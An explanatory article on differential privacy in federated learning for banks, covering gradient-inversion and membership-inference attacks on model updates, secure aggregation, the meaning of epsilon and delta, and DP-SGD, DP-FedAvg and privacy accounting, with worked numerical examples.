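# Differential privacy in federated learning for finance: what epsilon and delta promise and what they cost in accuracy

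## Why would banks that share only model updates still need differential privacy?

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own records. The participants send a coordinating server only their model updates, which are the changes that local training made to the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person, transaction or firm from the output of a computation. Engineers usually meet the limit by adding random noise. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, measure how strict the limit is. Banks are testing the two techniques together on models that detect fraud and money laundering or score loan applications.

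McMahan, Moore and colleagues devised federated learning at Google for mobile phones, which are numerous and often offline (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). Researchers now call this the cross-device setting. In the cross-silo setting, the participants are a few institutions that stay connected throughout. Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni point out in *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) that finance has both: a bank might train a model across its customers' banking apps or its payment terminals, but a fraud model that several banks build together is cross-silo.

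### One round of training

Take five banks, a server, and a neural network that scores each payment as fraudulent or legitimate. The method of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, repeats the following round until the model stops improving:

1. The server sends every bank the current model, which is a list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each bank trains that model on its own payments. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient (how the model's error on the batch would change with each parameter), moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next batch.
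3. Each bank sends its new parameters back. Sending only the difference from the old ones comes to the same thing, since the server knows the old ones.
4. The server averages the five sets, weighting each bank by its number of records. A bank with 400,000 of the group's million payments gets a weight of 0.4.

In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each bank computes and sends a single gradient. Most of the attacks described below target FedSGD, because one gradient is easier to work backwards from than the result of many steps.

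### What the banks gain

Fraud is rare, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model. If 60 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is right 99.4% of the time but catches no fraud. Suppose another model flags 50 payments, 40 of them fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 40/50, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 40/60, or 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67), or about 0.73, and it is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision is often very low in practice. Kennedy and colleagues cite an estimate that over 98% of anti-money-laundering alerts are false.

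In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), researchers from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security firm DeepTempo measured the gain from federation on five simulated banks. Each bank had 200,000 synthetic payments, between 0.50% and 0.60% of them fraudulent. No bank's training data held all four types of fraud, which included large payments from accounts only hours old and sudden activity on dormant accounts. The mean F1 was 0.643 when banks trained alone, 0.903 with federated averaging and 0.925 when all the records were pooled. Most of the gain came from types of fraud that a bank had never seen, on which the shared model scored above 0.94 at some banks. The gain is probably overstated because the simulated fraud followed fixed rules and the types were divided neatly between banks,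 but the mechanism is plausible for real banks.

Pooling the data does slightly better still, but few banks could do it. Kennedy and colleagues list legal restrictions on sharing customer data, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, and the risk of a breach at the central store. The banks are also rivals, and a list of who pays whom, and how much, is valuable to a competitor.

### How an update can expose a payment

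Banks calculate the updates from customer records, and those records can sometimes be recovered from the updates. The simplest example is a fraud model with one layer. It multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability of fraud, p. Let y be 1 if the payment was fraudulent and 0 if not. Under the usual training loss (cross-entropy), the gradient for the weight on feature x is (p − y) × x, and the gradient for the bias is p − y.

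Suppose a bank trains a logistic regression model on a single fraudulent payment of 4.2 thousand dollars, from an account half a day old that has made 8 payments in the past hour. All the parameters start at zero, so the predicted fraud probability p is 0.5. The label y is 1 for fraud, so p − y is −0.5. The bank sends gradients of −2.1, −0.25 and −4.0 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. The server divides the first three numbers by the last and recovers the payment's exact values, 4.2, 0.5 and 8. It also learns that the payment was labeled as fraud, since p − y is negative only when y is 1.

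*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to the first layer of deeper networks. With a batch of 32 payments, the division on the one-layer model returns a weighted mixture of all 32, and an attacker can recover little else because four numbers cannot determine 32 payments. Larger networks provide many more equations. Their first layer typically has hundreds of units, or neurons, each of which responds to some payments and stays at zero for the rest. If only one payment in the batch activates a neuron, the division for that neuron returns that payment exactly.

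Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extend this trick. They recover the isolated records, subtract their contribution from the gradient, and look for neurons that now have only one record left. On a table of smartphone sensor readings, a server that only observed an honest FedSGD round recovered every record in a batch of 64, 47.5% of a batch of 128 and 11.5% of a batch of 256. However, their network's first layer had 1,000 neurons, each of which can reveal at most one record. The first layer of Roth and colleagues' fraud network has 64, and the network includes a normalisation step that the attack does not allow for, so these recovery rates would not apply to it unchanged.

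### Gradient inversion on tables

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training records from updates, and it does not require isolating a neuron. In the most common version, the attacker makes up a batch of records, computes the gradient they would produce on the same model, and repeatedly adjusts the records to bring that gradient closer to the one the bank sent.

Reconstructing customer data from model updates is harder for tables than for photographs. Categories such as marital status cannot shift by small amounts, and nobody can tell by eye whether a reconstructed row is right, since almost any row looks plausible. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović et al., 2022) gets around both problems. It lets each category be a blend of its possible values during the search, then repeats the search from many random starts, matches up the rows and takes the median. Values on which the runs agree are usually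 correct, so the attacker also learns which parts of the reconstruction to trust.

TabLeak's main test used census records and a small, untrained network. The attacker was an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. From batches of 32 records, the attack recovered 79.3% of the features, against 58.0% for guessing at random from each feature's typical distribution. At 128 records the figures were 71.4% and 61.2%, but the quarter of features on which repeated runs of the attack agreed most were about 94% correct. The attack also worked on three other datasets, including one of German loan applicants. Against a one-layer model with 32 records it did worse than guessing, as expected from the arithmetic above.

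Federated averaging makes it harder to reconstruct records, because the server sees only the result of many local steps. After forty local steps on 32 records, TabLeak still recovered 73.7% of the features, given the correct labels. But a bank that makes one pass over 200,000 payments in batches of 64 takes about 3,000 steps before it sends an update. Reconstructing those payments would be much harder than in any of the main tests, so the headline percentages don't measure a large bank's exposure.

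A dishonest server can do far more. Diana and colleagues had the server choose model parameters that split a participant's dataset into smaller pieces each round, until each piece held one record. The server recovered all 2,048 of its target's income records in 11 rounds and could check mathematically that each was genuine. The attack needs the participant to load the parameters without inspecting them, return one gradient computed over its whole dataset, and take part in every round. Banks in a cross-silo federation meet the last condition by design, while phones often don't.

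### Membership inference

An attacker who already holds a record may want to know whether a bank trained on it. This attack, called membership inference, works because models tend to fit the records they trained on a little better than new ones. The simplest version feeds the record to the model and checks whether the error is suspiciously low. Stronger versions, several of which *United We Defend* (2026) tests, track the error or the model's confidence over many rounds, or check whether the record's gradient points in the same direction as a bank's update. One of them, FedMIA, uses the other participants' updates as a baseline for what to expect when the record is absent.

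In banking, the fact that a customer's record was in a training set can itself be confidential. If a model is trained only on accounts that banks have reported for suspected money laundering, anyone who can show that a customer's record was in the training set learns that the customer's account was reported.

### Who can look, and what secure aggregation hides

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) singles out the server as the most worrying observer, because it alone receives every participant's update. Secure aggregation deals with that. In the common design, each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every update then looks like noise on arrival, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. The protocol changes what the server sees and leaves the other observers where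 they were:

| Observer | Without secure aggregation | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Each bank's update in every round, and the shared model | The sum of the updates in every round, and the shared model |
| Another bank | The shared model in every round, and its own update | The same |
| Anyone with access to the finished model | The final parameters, or only the scores | The same |

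Some designs hide even the sum of the updates from the server. A group of pharmaceutical companies built such a system, and *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) makes a serious case for stopping there, without adding differential privacy. A participant could still find out that some company had used a given training record, but could not tell which one, as long as every company took part in every round. Because the companies were also bound by contracts, the project judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the model lost no quality. Five banks bound by contract could make the same argument, but it is weaker for them because a customer's bank is often easy to find out. It also no longer holds once the model reaches a vendor or thief who is not bound by the contract.

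Summing the updates also gives each bank limited protection, particularly in a small group. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper bound on the information that one round's sum carries about one participant. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of participants, and by the paper's formula it is between four and five times larger for five banks than for twenty. Leakage grows with the number of rounds. The bound also assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution, which is not true of banks with different kinds of fraud. Any bank can also subtract its own update from the sum, so if four of five banks share their updates with each other, they can calculate the fifth's.

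Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that secure aggregation protects only weakly against membership inference, even within a single round. Updates have so many dimensions that summing a few independent ones does not hide any of them, and they recommend adding noise. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that even a perfect implementation fails against a server that departs from the protocol, however many participants there are.

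Encrypting the updates does not protect the finished model, since the banks want to use it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this problem output privacy and says a complete system must address it separately.

### Training with and without one customer

Differential privacy applies to the output of training, no matter who holds it. Suppose the banks train their model twice, once with a customer's records and once without, changing nothing else. If someone who studies the output cannot reliably tell which run produced it, the output cannot have revealed much about that customer. This holds for membership inference, gradient inversion, and attacks not yet invented.

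Ordinary training can reveal whether a particular record was used. In the one-payment example, the bank's update is −2.1, −0.25, −4.0 and −0.5 with the payment and nothing without it. Adding random noise makes it possible for either run to produce the same numbers. When Vero and colleagues added a little noise to each gradient, TabLeak's success on batches of 32 fell from 79.3% to 58.0%, no better than guessing. But they had not limited how large a single record's gradient could be, so there is no guarantee that a better attack would also fail. Differential privacy provides a guarantee by limiting how far the probabilities of any output may differ between the two runs. Epsilon sets that limit, delta allows a small exception, and the banks must decide whether the runs differ by one payment, one customer or one whole bank.

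## What do epsilon and delta actually promise?

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, according to *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024). Their definition had only epsilon (ε). Dwork and a second group of colleagues added delta (δ) in another paper that year. Mironov explains in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) that they wanted to describe Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which no value of ε alone can describe. Private training normally uses Gaussian noise, so banks will usually encounter the version with both numbers.

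### The definition, symbol by symbol

A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole procedure, including the noise, such as a full training run by a group of banks. Its output is everything the observer sees. D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data, which in this section is one customer. The inequality must hold for every pair in both directions, so either dataset may be the one that contains the customer. S is any collection of outputs, such as "all models that give this payment a score above 0.9". The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the noise. The factor e^ε is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 22,026 at ε = 10.

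Suppose a bank publishes the number of accounts it reported last month for suspected money laundering, after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. An observer knows of 40 reported accounts and wants to know whether customer X's is the forty-first. Let S be all published numbers above 41.5. If the bank reported X, the true count is 41 and the published number falls in S with probability 0.309. If it did not, the true count is 40 and the probability is 0.067. The first probability is 4.6 times the second, but ε = 1 with δ = 0 allows a ratio of at most e, about 2.718. The inequality holds for S once δ reaches 0.309 − 2.718 × 0.067, or 0.127, and this δ is enough for every other choice of S as well. The release therefore satisfies (1, 0.127)-differential privacy.

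No finite ε would be enough if δ stayed at zero, because the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as the published number increases. For published numbers above 45 the ratio is about 110, although such numbers hardly ever occur. Delta lets the definition tolerate these rare outputs. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

### What epsilon does to an observer's odds

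Pure differential privacy has a simple reading in terms of odds. If an observer thinks there is a probability p that a customer is in the data, the odds are p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies those odds by a ratio: how probable the output is with the customer in the data, divided by how probable it is without. The definition caps that ratio at e^ε, so

odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds before

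An observer who starts at a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. At ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 1, which is a probability of 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. An observer who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99 and can reach at most 2.7%.

| ε | Odds can rise by at most | Ceiling from a 50% prior | Ceiling from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
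| 3 | 20.1 times | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.6% |

How confident someone can become in a suspicion about a customer depends heavily on how likely they thought it was to begin with. At ε = 3, someone who gave it even odds may end up nearly sure, while someone who had no particular reason to suspect it is still probably wrong. At ε = 10, both could become almost certain, so ε alone rules out almost nothing.

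Some procedures reach these ceilings, and the simplest is randomised response. The bank answers the question "did you report X?" truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise. At ε = 1 it answers truthfully 73.1% of the time, so an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the bank reported X should raise that to 73.1% after hearing "yes".

The limit on the odds doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge of everyone else or their computing power. But it applies to two datasets that differ in one customer. Suppose X is one of three directors of a company, and the bank tends to report such people together. An observer who detects traces of the other two learns something about X, even if X's own record adds nothing. The limit for all three directors together is e^(3ε), because each can contribute a factor of e^ε.

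Mironov gives another reading, based on a customer's decision about whether to be in the data. Suppose that without X's record there is a 1% chance that the trained model leads some lender to turn X down. With the record, at ε = 1, the chance is at most 2.7%. The same limit on the relative increase applies to the chance of any other consequence of the output.

### The privacy loss varies from run to run

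The cap on the odds describes the worst output, and most outputs reveal less. The quantity that tracks this is the privacy loss. For a particular output y it is the logarithm of the ratio from Bayes' rule:

L(y) = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] )

For continuous outputs, probability densities replace the probabilities. Seeing y multiplies the observer's odds by exactly e^L. Because the noise makes y random, L is random too, and pure differential privacy means that L never exceeds ε.

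In the count example, the privacy loss is y − 40.5 when the bank publishes y. If the bank publishes 41, the loss is 0.5 and the observer's odds that it reported X rise by a factor of 1.6. If the noise pushes the number to 44, the loss is 3.5 and the odds rise 33-fold, so an observer who thought there was a 1% chance that the bank reported X now thinks there is a 25% chance. If the bank publishes 39, the loss is −1.5, and the observer becomes less inclined to believe that the bank reported X, even though it did.

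The loss in this example follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. More generally, if σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the most that one customer can change the result, the loss has mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, as Balle and Wang (2018) set out in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. Doubling the noise cuts the mean loss to a quarter and halves its standard deviation. A bell curve has no upper limit, so the loss can exceed any ε, and δ has to account for the cases where it does.

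Losses from independent releases add up. If the bank uses randomised response at ε = 1 to answer the question about X twice, and X was in fact reported, the loss is 2 when both answers are "yes" (probability 0.53), 0 when they differ (0.39) and −2 when both are "no" (0.07). The worst-case loss has doubled, but it occurs only about half the time. Over the thousands of noisy steps in a training run, the worst case becomes extremely rare, so privacy accountants can calculate a smaller total ε.

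### One amount of noise, many pairs

The count satisfies (1, 0.127), but that is only one of infinitely many true statements about it. Balle and Wang proved exactly which ones hold. A single Gaussian release satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε × Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. The first term is the probability, with the customer in the data, of an output whose privacy loss exceeds ε. The second is the probability of those same outputs without the customer, multiplied by e^ε. The formula is thus the definition applied to the set S on which it is hardest to satisfy. At σ = 1 and ε = 1 it gives 0.309 − 2.718 × 0.067 = 0.127, as before.

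Keeping σ at 1 and changing only ε gives the following:

| ε | Smallest δ that makes the statement true | Chance that the loss exceeds ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0062 |
| 4.38 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| 5.8 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000006 |

Every row describes the same noise and the same protection. A bank could truthfully report this release as "ε = 1" or "ε = 5.8", and anyone who compared the two without looking at δ would think the first far safer. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that this lets whoever reports the guarantee pick a δ that makes ε look small. The choice of δ can also make a guarantee look worse than it is. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data of the 2020 census, which lets the odds rise about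 330-million-fold. The figure came from converting a guarantee for Gaussian-type noise into one pair at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the original guarantee limited an attacker far more tightly than the pair suggests.

Many researchers have used an older formula that adds too little noise at large ε. It sets σ to √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, and its proof covers only ε below 1. For ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001 it gives σ = 0.48, but the exact formula shows that this much noise achieves only δ = 0.000023 at ε = 10, more than twice the stated value. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists papers that applied the older formula to values where it fails. At small ε the formula adds more noise than needed, which reduces accuracy. At ε = 1, the edge of its range, and the same δ, it gives σ = 4.84 when 3.73 would be enough.

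### Is delta the risk of accidental exposure?

Kennedy and colleagues describe ε as "privacy loss" and δ as "risk of accidental data exposure" in their account of a study in which five simulated banks trained an anti-money-laundering model. This description of δ is common, and it is exactly right for some procedures.

Suppose a program normally prints nothing, but with probability 0.00001 prints the bank's entire customer file. This program satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, and here δ is the probability that it prints everyone's data. When the file appears, the privacy loss is infinite, because output containing X's record could not have occurred without X. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, call this catastrophic failure and confirm that δ is always an upper bound on its probability.

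Gaussian noise never fails in this way, because any published count is possible under either dataset and the loss is therefore always finite. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explains that after a Gaussian release, the probability an observer assigns to the customer being in the data can approach 1 but never reach it. When this noise is added to model updates, the chance that the mechanism publishes a record outright is zero, whatever δ is. A customer's whole record could still leak through something like a software bug or a stolen database, but δ does not measure those risks.

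A more careful version of the gloss takes δ to be the chance that the loss exceeds ε. This is also wrong, and it errs in the unsafe direction. In the last table the chance of exceeding ε is larger than δ in every row: four times larger at ε = 3 and about five times larger at ε = 4.38. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, show why. The smallest valid δ is an average over all outputs in which an output counts for nothing if its loss is below ε, and otherwise counts for

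1 − e^(ε − L)

δ weights each output by how far its privacy loss exceeds ε. An output that exceeds ε by 0.1 has a weight of 0.095, one that exceeds it by 1 has a weight of 0.63, and only an infinite loss has full weight. With Gaussian noise, most outputs whose loss exceeds ε exceed it only slightly, so δ is well below the probability of exceeding ε. With the program that prints the customer file, every output containing the file has full weight, so δ equals the probability of printing it.

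The gap can be much wider than in the Gaussian case. By the weighting above, randomised response with its parameter set to 1.01 instead of 1 satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0073. Yet the loss exceeds ε whenever the bank tells the truth, which is 73% of the time. This does little harm because the loss is then 1.01, barely more than 1.

A pair does guarantee a weaker limit on the tail at a higher threshold. Saeidian and colleagues show that the chance of a loss above 2ε is at most δ / (1 − e^(−ε)). For the pair (3, 0.0015), the chance of a loss above 6 is at most 0.16%. The true figure for Gaussian noise is about 2 in 100 million, but the bound has to hold for every procedure that satisfies the pair.

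Researchers once defined δ as the chance that the loss exceeds ε, but under that definition, simplifying an output can appear to weaken its privacy. In the earlier example, where the bank answers the question about X twice, the chance that the combined loss exceeds 0.5 is 0.53. If the observer throws the second answer away, the loss is 1 whenever the remaining answer is true, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 rises to 0.73. Nobody can learn more about X by discarding an answer, so a good measure of privacy loss should not rise. The (ε, δ) definition avoids this problem because anything computed from a protected output keeps the same guarantee. For the banks, this means that noisy updates also protect the averaged model, the fraud scores it produces, and whatever a vendor later builds on top.

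A bank that wants δ to be the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε can still get that guarantee from Gaussian noise by adding more of it. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a formula for how much is needed, counting losses beyond ε in either direction. By that formula, (ε, δ) = (3, 0.0015) requires σ = 1.14 instead of 1.

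A factor of five on a probability of one in 100,000 will rarely change a decision. The phrase "risk of accidental data exposure" is more misleading about the other 99,999 cases. A compliance officer who reads that a model has ε = 4.38 and δ = 0.00001 could conclude that customer data are safe except for a one-in-100,000 accident. The phrase draws attention to δ, but most of the risk is in ε, since an observer's odds may rise up to 80-fold without any accident.

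### Why delta should be far below one divided by the number of records

The same (ε, δ) pair can describe a procedure whose privacy degrades gradually, as with Gaussian noise, or one that occasionally publishes everything. Mironov makes this objection to the (ε, δ) definition in general. The usual protection is to choose δ so small that even the worst procedure the pair allows would be tolerable.

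If a bank has 200,000 customer records and the unit of privacy is one record, a program that publishes one randomly chosen record in full exposes any given customer with probability 1/200,000, or 0.000005. The program satisfies the definition with that δ, yet it violates somebody's privacy on every run. With δ = 0.00001, a value that appears often in machine-learning papers, the definition would permit the bank to publish two complete records on every run. Five such banks, with a million records between them, could publish ten.

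A program that publishes each record independently with probability δ shows why δ must be very small. At δ = 0.00001, a bank with 200,000 records has an 86% chance of exposing at least one customer. At δ = 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸), the chance is 0.2%. With Gaussian noise at σ = 1, moving to the smaller δ raises the reported ε only from 4.38 to 5.8, with no change in the noise.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the 2023 NIST draft by Near and Darais, calls a δ of 0.00001 reasonable in most cases, provided that the procedure uses Gaussian noise and ε and δ are only a way of reporting its guarantee. Near and Darais argue that Gaussian noise cannot fail catastrophically, so δ only selects a point on the curve of ε and δ values that the procedure satisfies. This argument is sound if the reader knows which noise the banks used and trusts the implementation. A regulator who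 sees only ε and δ doesn't know the type of noise or whether the implementation is reliable, so for a bank of 200,000 records a smaller δ is safer to quote. Even a very small δ guards only against the worst outcome. If ε is 10, an observer's odds that a particular record was used can still rise 22,000-fold.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't prevent anyone from learning facts about people in general. Kifer and colleagues illustrate this with the American study that established the link between smoking and lung cancer. Anyone who sees a young smoker can infer a higher risk of cancer, and an insurer may charge the smoker more because of it. But the study didn't breach the smoker's privacy, because it ended before the smoker was born.

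The same applies to a shared fraud model. If large payments from accounts only hours old are often fraudulent, the model should learn that, and it will then flag a new customer's large payment whether or not the customer's own records were in the training data. The guarantee limits only the difference those records made, so the model may still reveal something about the customer even with a valid ε of 0.1. If the definition ruled this out, no useful model could satisfy it, because training is meant to find patterns that apply to people outside the data.

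A guarantee for each customer may not protect a bank's business secrets. Suppose a rival wants to know whether a bank suffered a wave of fraud through dormant accounts last spring that involved 500 customers. The datasets with and without the wave differ in 500 customers instead of one, so at ε = 1 per customer the limit on the rival's odds is e^500, which is too high to offer any protection. A model's performance on such frauds might well reveal whether the wave happened. The same applies to a bank's market share, its typical loan size or its entry into a new region. Near and Darais state the general rule that differential privacy does not stop anyone from telling two situations apart if the unit of privacy does not capture the difference between them. Protecting such secrets requires a guarantee in which the unit is the whole bank.

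The guarantee also covers only the outputs that M produces. In federated averaging, each bank's weight depends on its number of records, so a bank may send an exact count to the server alongside its noisy update. An observer who knows every record except X's could use that count to find out whether X is in the data, however small the ε on the update. The Census Bureau faced a version of this problem because it had published the exact US population. As Kifer and colleagues explain, it therefore stated its guarantee for pairs of datasets that are the same size and differ only in the contents of one person's record. This protects what a record contains but not whether it is in the data. When a model is trained only on accounts that banks have reported, an account's presence is itself sensitive, so the banks would do better to weight every update equally or add noise to the counts as well.

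## How is noise added to model updates, and how is epsilon added up over a training run?

A bank can add noise at every step of its own training, or the group can add noise once a round to the banks' combined updates. Both methods first cap how much any one contribution can change the result, because the privacy guarantee depends on the size of the noise relative to that cap. Privacy accounting is then used to calculate ε and δ from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the way the bank picks its batches.

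### DP-SGD: noise at every step

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Inside a bank, each training step runs as follows:

1. The bank puts each of its N records into the batch independently, with probability q. Batch sizes therefore vary around a planned size b = qN.
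2. It computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
3. It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks any gradient longer than the clipping norm C until its length is exactly C.
4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by b and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

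After local training, the bank sends its new parameters to the server, as in ordinary federated averaging. Those parameters depend on the bank's records only through the noisy sums, so the privacy guarantee covers them.

The single fraudulent payment from the earlier example had the gradient −2.1, −0.25, −4.0 and −0.5, which has a length of 4.55. With C = 1, the bank shrinks it to −0.46, −0.05, −0.88 and −0.11. Clipping alone would not protect the payment, because it scales all four numbers by the same factor, so dividing the first three by the last still gives 4.2, 0.5 and 8. Noise makes that division unreliable. At σ = 1, each entry gets a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which is much larger than the last entry, −0.11. Clipping is still necessary, because without it a payment with a very long gradient would stand out above any fixed amount of noise.

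Clipping each gradient puts a known limit on how far one record can move the model at each training step. Abadi and colleagues chose this over the simpler method of training normally and adding noise to the finished parameters, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the final parameters of a neural network. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

If C is small, clipping changes the direction of the average gradient and the model learns the wrong thing, but a larger C adds more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC. C does not affect ε, which depends on σ, the batches and the number of steps.

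### DP-FedAvg: noise once a round

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, moved the clipping and noise from single gradients to whole updates, which protects a participant's entire contribution instead of one record. They designed the method, DP-FedAvg, for phones. One round goes like this:

1. The server selects each participant independently with probability q.
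2. Each selected participant trains on its own data for many steps. After every step it checks how far its parameters have moved from the shared model, and pulls them back if the distance exceeds the clipping norm.
3. It sends the difference between its parameters and the shared model.
4. The server computes a weighted sum of these differences. Each weight depends on the participant's number of records, up to a ceiling. The server then divides by the total weight it expected to select, because the weight it actually selected would depend on who took part.
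5. The server adds Gaussian noise to this average, in proportion to the most that one participant could have changed it, and updates the shared model.

The method works well when the population is very large. The language model reached ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹ after roughly 5,000 rounds, with 763,430 users and about 5,000 of them in each round. With 100 million users and the same noise, ε would have been 1.2.

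Five banks cannot get the same benefit, because all of them take part in every round and everyone knows it. At σ = 1, twenty rounds would give an ε of about 28 at δ = 0.00001. Reducing ε to 1 would require raising σ to about 17. The noise on each parameter would then have a standard deviation of 17 clipping norms, while the sum of the five updates is at most 5 clipping norms long.

### How the loss grows over many steps

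Those figures come from adding up the privacy loss over all the rounds. The losses add up as they would for independent releases, even though each training step starts from the noisy result of the one before. *A Randomized Approach for Tight Privacy Accounting* (2023) describes this property as the basis of most practical accounting.

Suppose a bank trains for 100 rounds, making one pass over its data in each, always in the same order, so that an observer knows which batch contains customer X's payment. At σ = 1, that batch has a privacy loss with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 in each round. Over 100 rounds the mean grows 100-fold to 50, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold to 10, which is the same loss as a single release with σ = 0.1. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that E passes over the data in a fixed order at noise multiplier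 σ are equivalent to one release at σ/√E.

For this run, Balle and Wang's formula gives ε = 92 at δ = 0.00001, and an ε that large guarantees nothing useful. Adding the ε of each round would give 100 × 4.38, or 438, and δ would also grow 100-fold.

### What random sampling adds

The observer in that example knew which step to look at, but in DP-SGD the bank picks each batch at random and keeps the choice secret. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) explains that a record influences only the steps that use it, so any one step is less likely to leak information about it.

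To see how much this helps, give the observer every advantage. The observer knows all the other payments and subtracts their gradients from the noisy sum, then measures what remains in the direction of X's gradient. Call that measurement y, in units of C. If X's payment is in the batch, y is normally distributed around 1, and if not, around 0. When the observer knows that the batch would contain the payment if X were in the data, seeing y multiplies the odds by

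R = e^((2y − 1) / (2σ²))

At σ = 1 and y = 3, R is 12.2, which is strong evidence. With random sampling, though, the payment would have entered this batch only with probability q, so the odds change by a factor of

1 − q + qR

With q = 0.00032, the same measurement raises the odds by only 0.36%, but the observer can collect such evidence at many more steps.

### From thousands of steps to one epsilon

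The last formula also leads to a short approximation for the whole run. For small q, the loss at one step is close to q(R − 1). When X's payment is absent, R has a mean of 1 and a variance of e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the loss has a standard deviation of about q√(e^(1/σ²) − 1). Over T steps the standard deviation grows by √T, and a sum of so many small random quantities approaches a bell curve. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that in the limit the run gives the same protection as one Gaussian release with a noise multiplier of 1/μ, where

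μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

Putting 1/μ into Balle and Wang's formula in place of σ gives ε for any δ. This ε is an estimate and can be too low. The formula applies only to batches that the bank picks record by record. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) derives a different formula for batches of fixed size.

Privacy accountants are programs or formulas that give a bound instead of an estimate. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which Mironov's Rényi differential privacy later absorbed. It computes the average of e^(λL), where L is the privacy loss of one step and λ is a number such as 10 or 20. Large values of λ give more weight to rare, large losses. The logarithms of these averages add up from step to step, and if A is their total, the run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

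ε = (A + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The accountant tries many values of λ and keeps the smallest ε. In one of Abadi and colleagues' examples, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, it gave ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method. But it loses some precision because a few averages cannot describe the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

Accountants based on privacy-loss distributions keep the whole distribution. They divide the possible losses of one step into narrow intervals, record the probability of each, and combine the distributions for all steps. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes one that returns both an upper and a lower bound on the true ε, so the user can see how large the numerical error could be. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) calls such accountants the tightest available, but notes that they usually provide no formula showing how changing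 σ or q affects ε.

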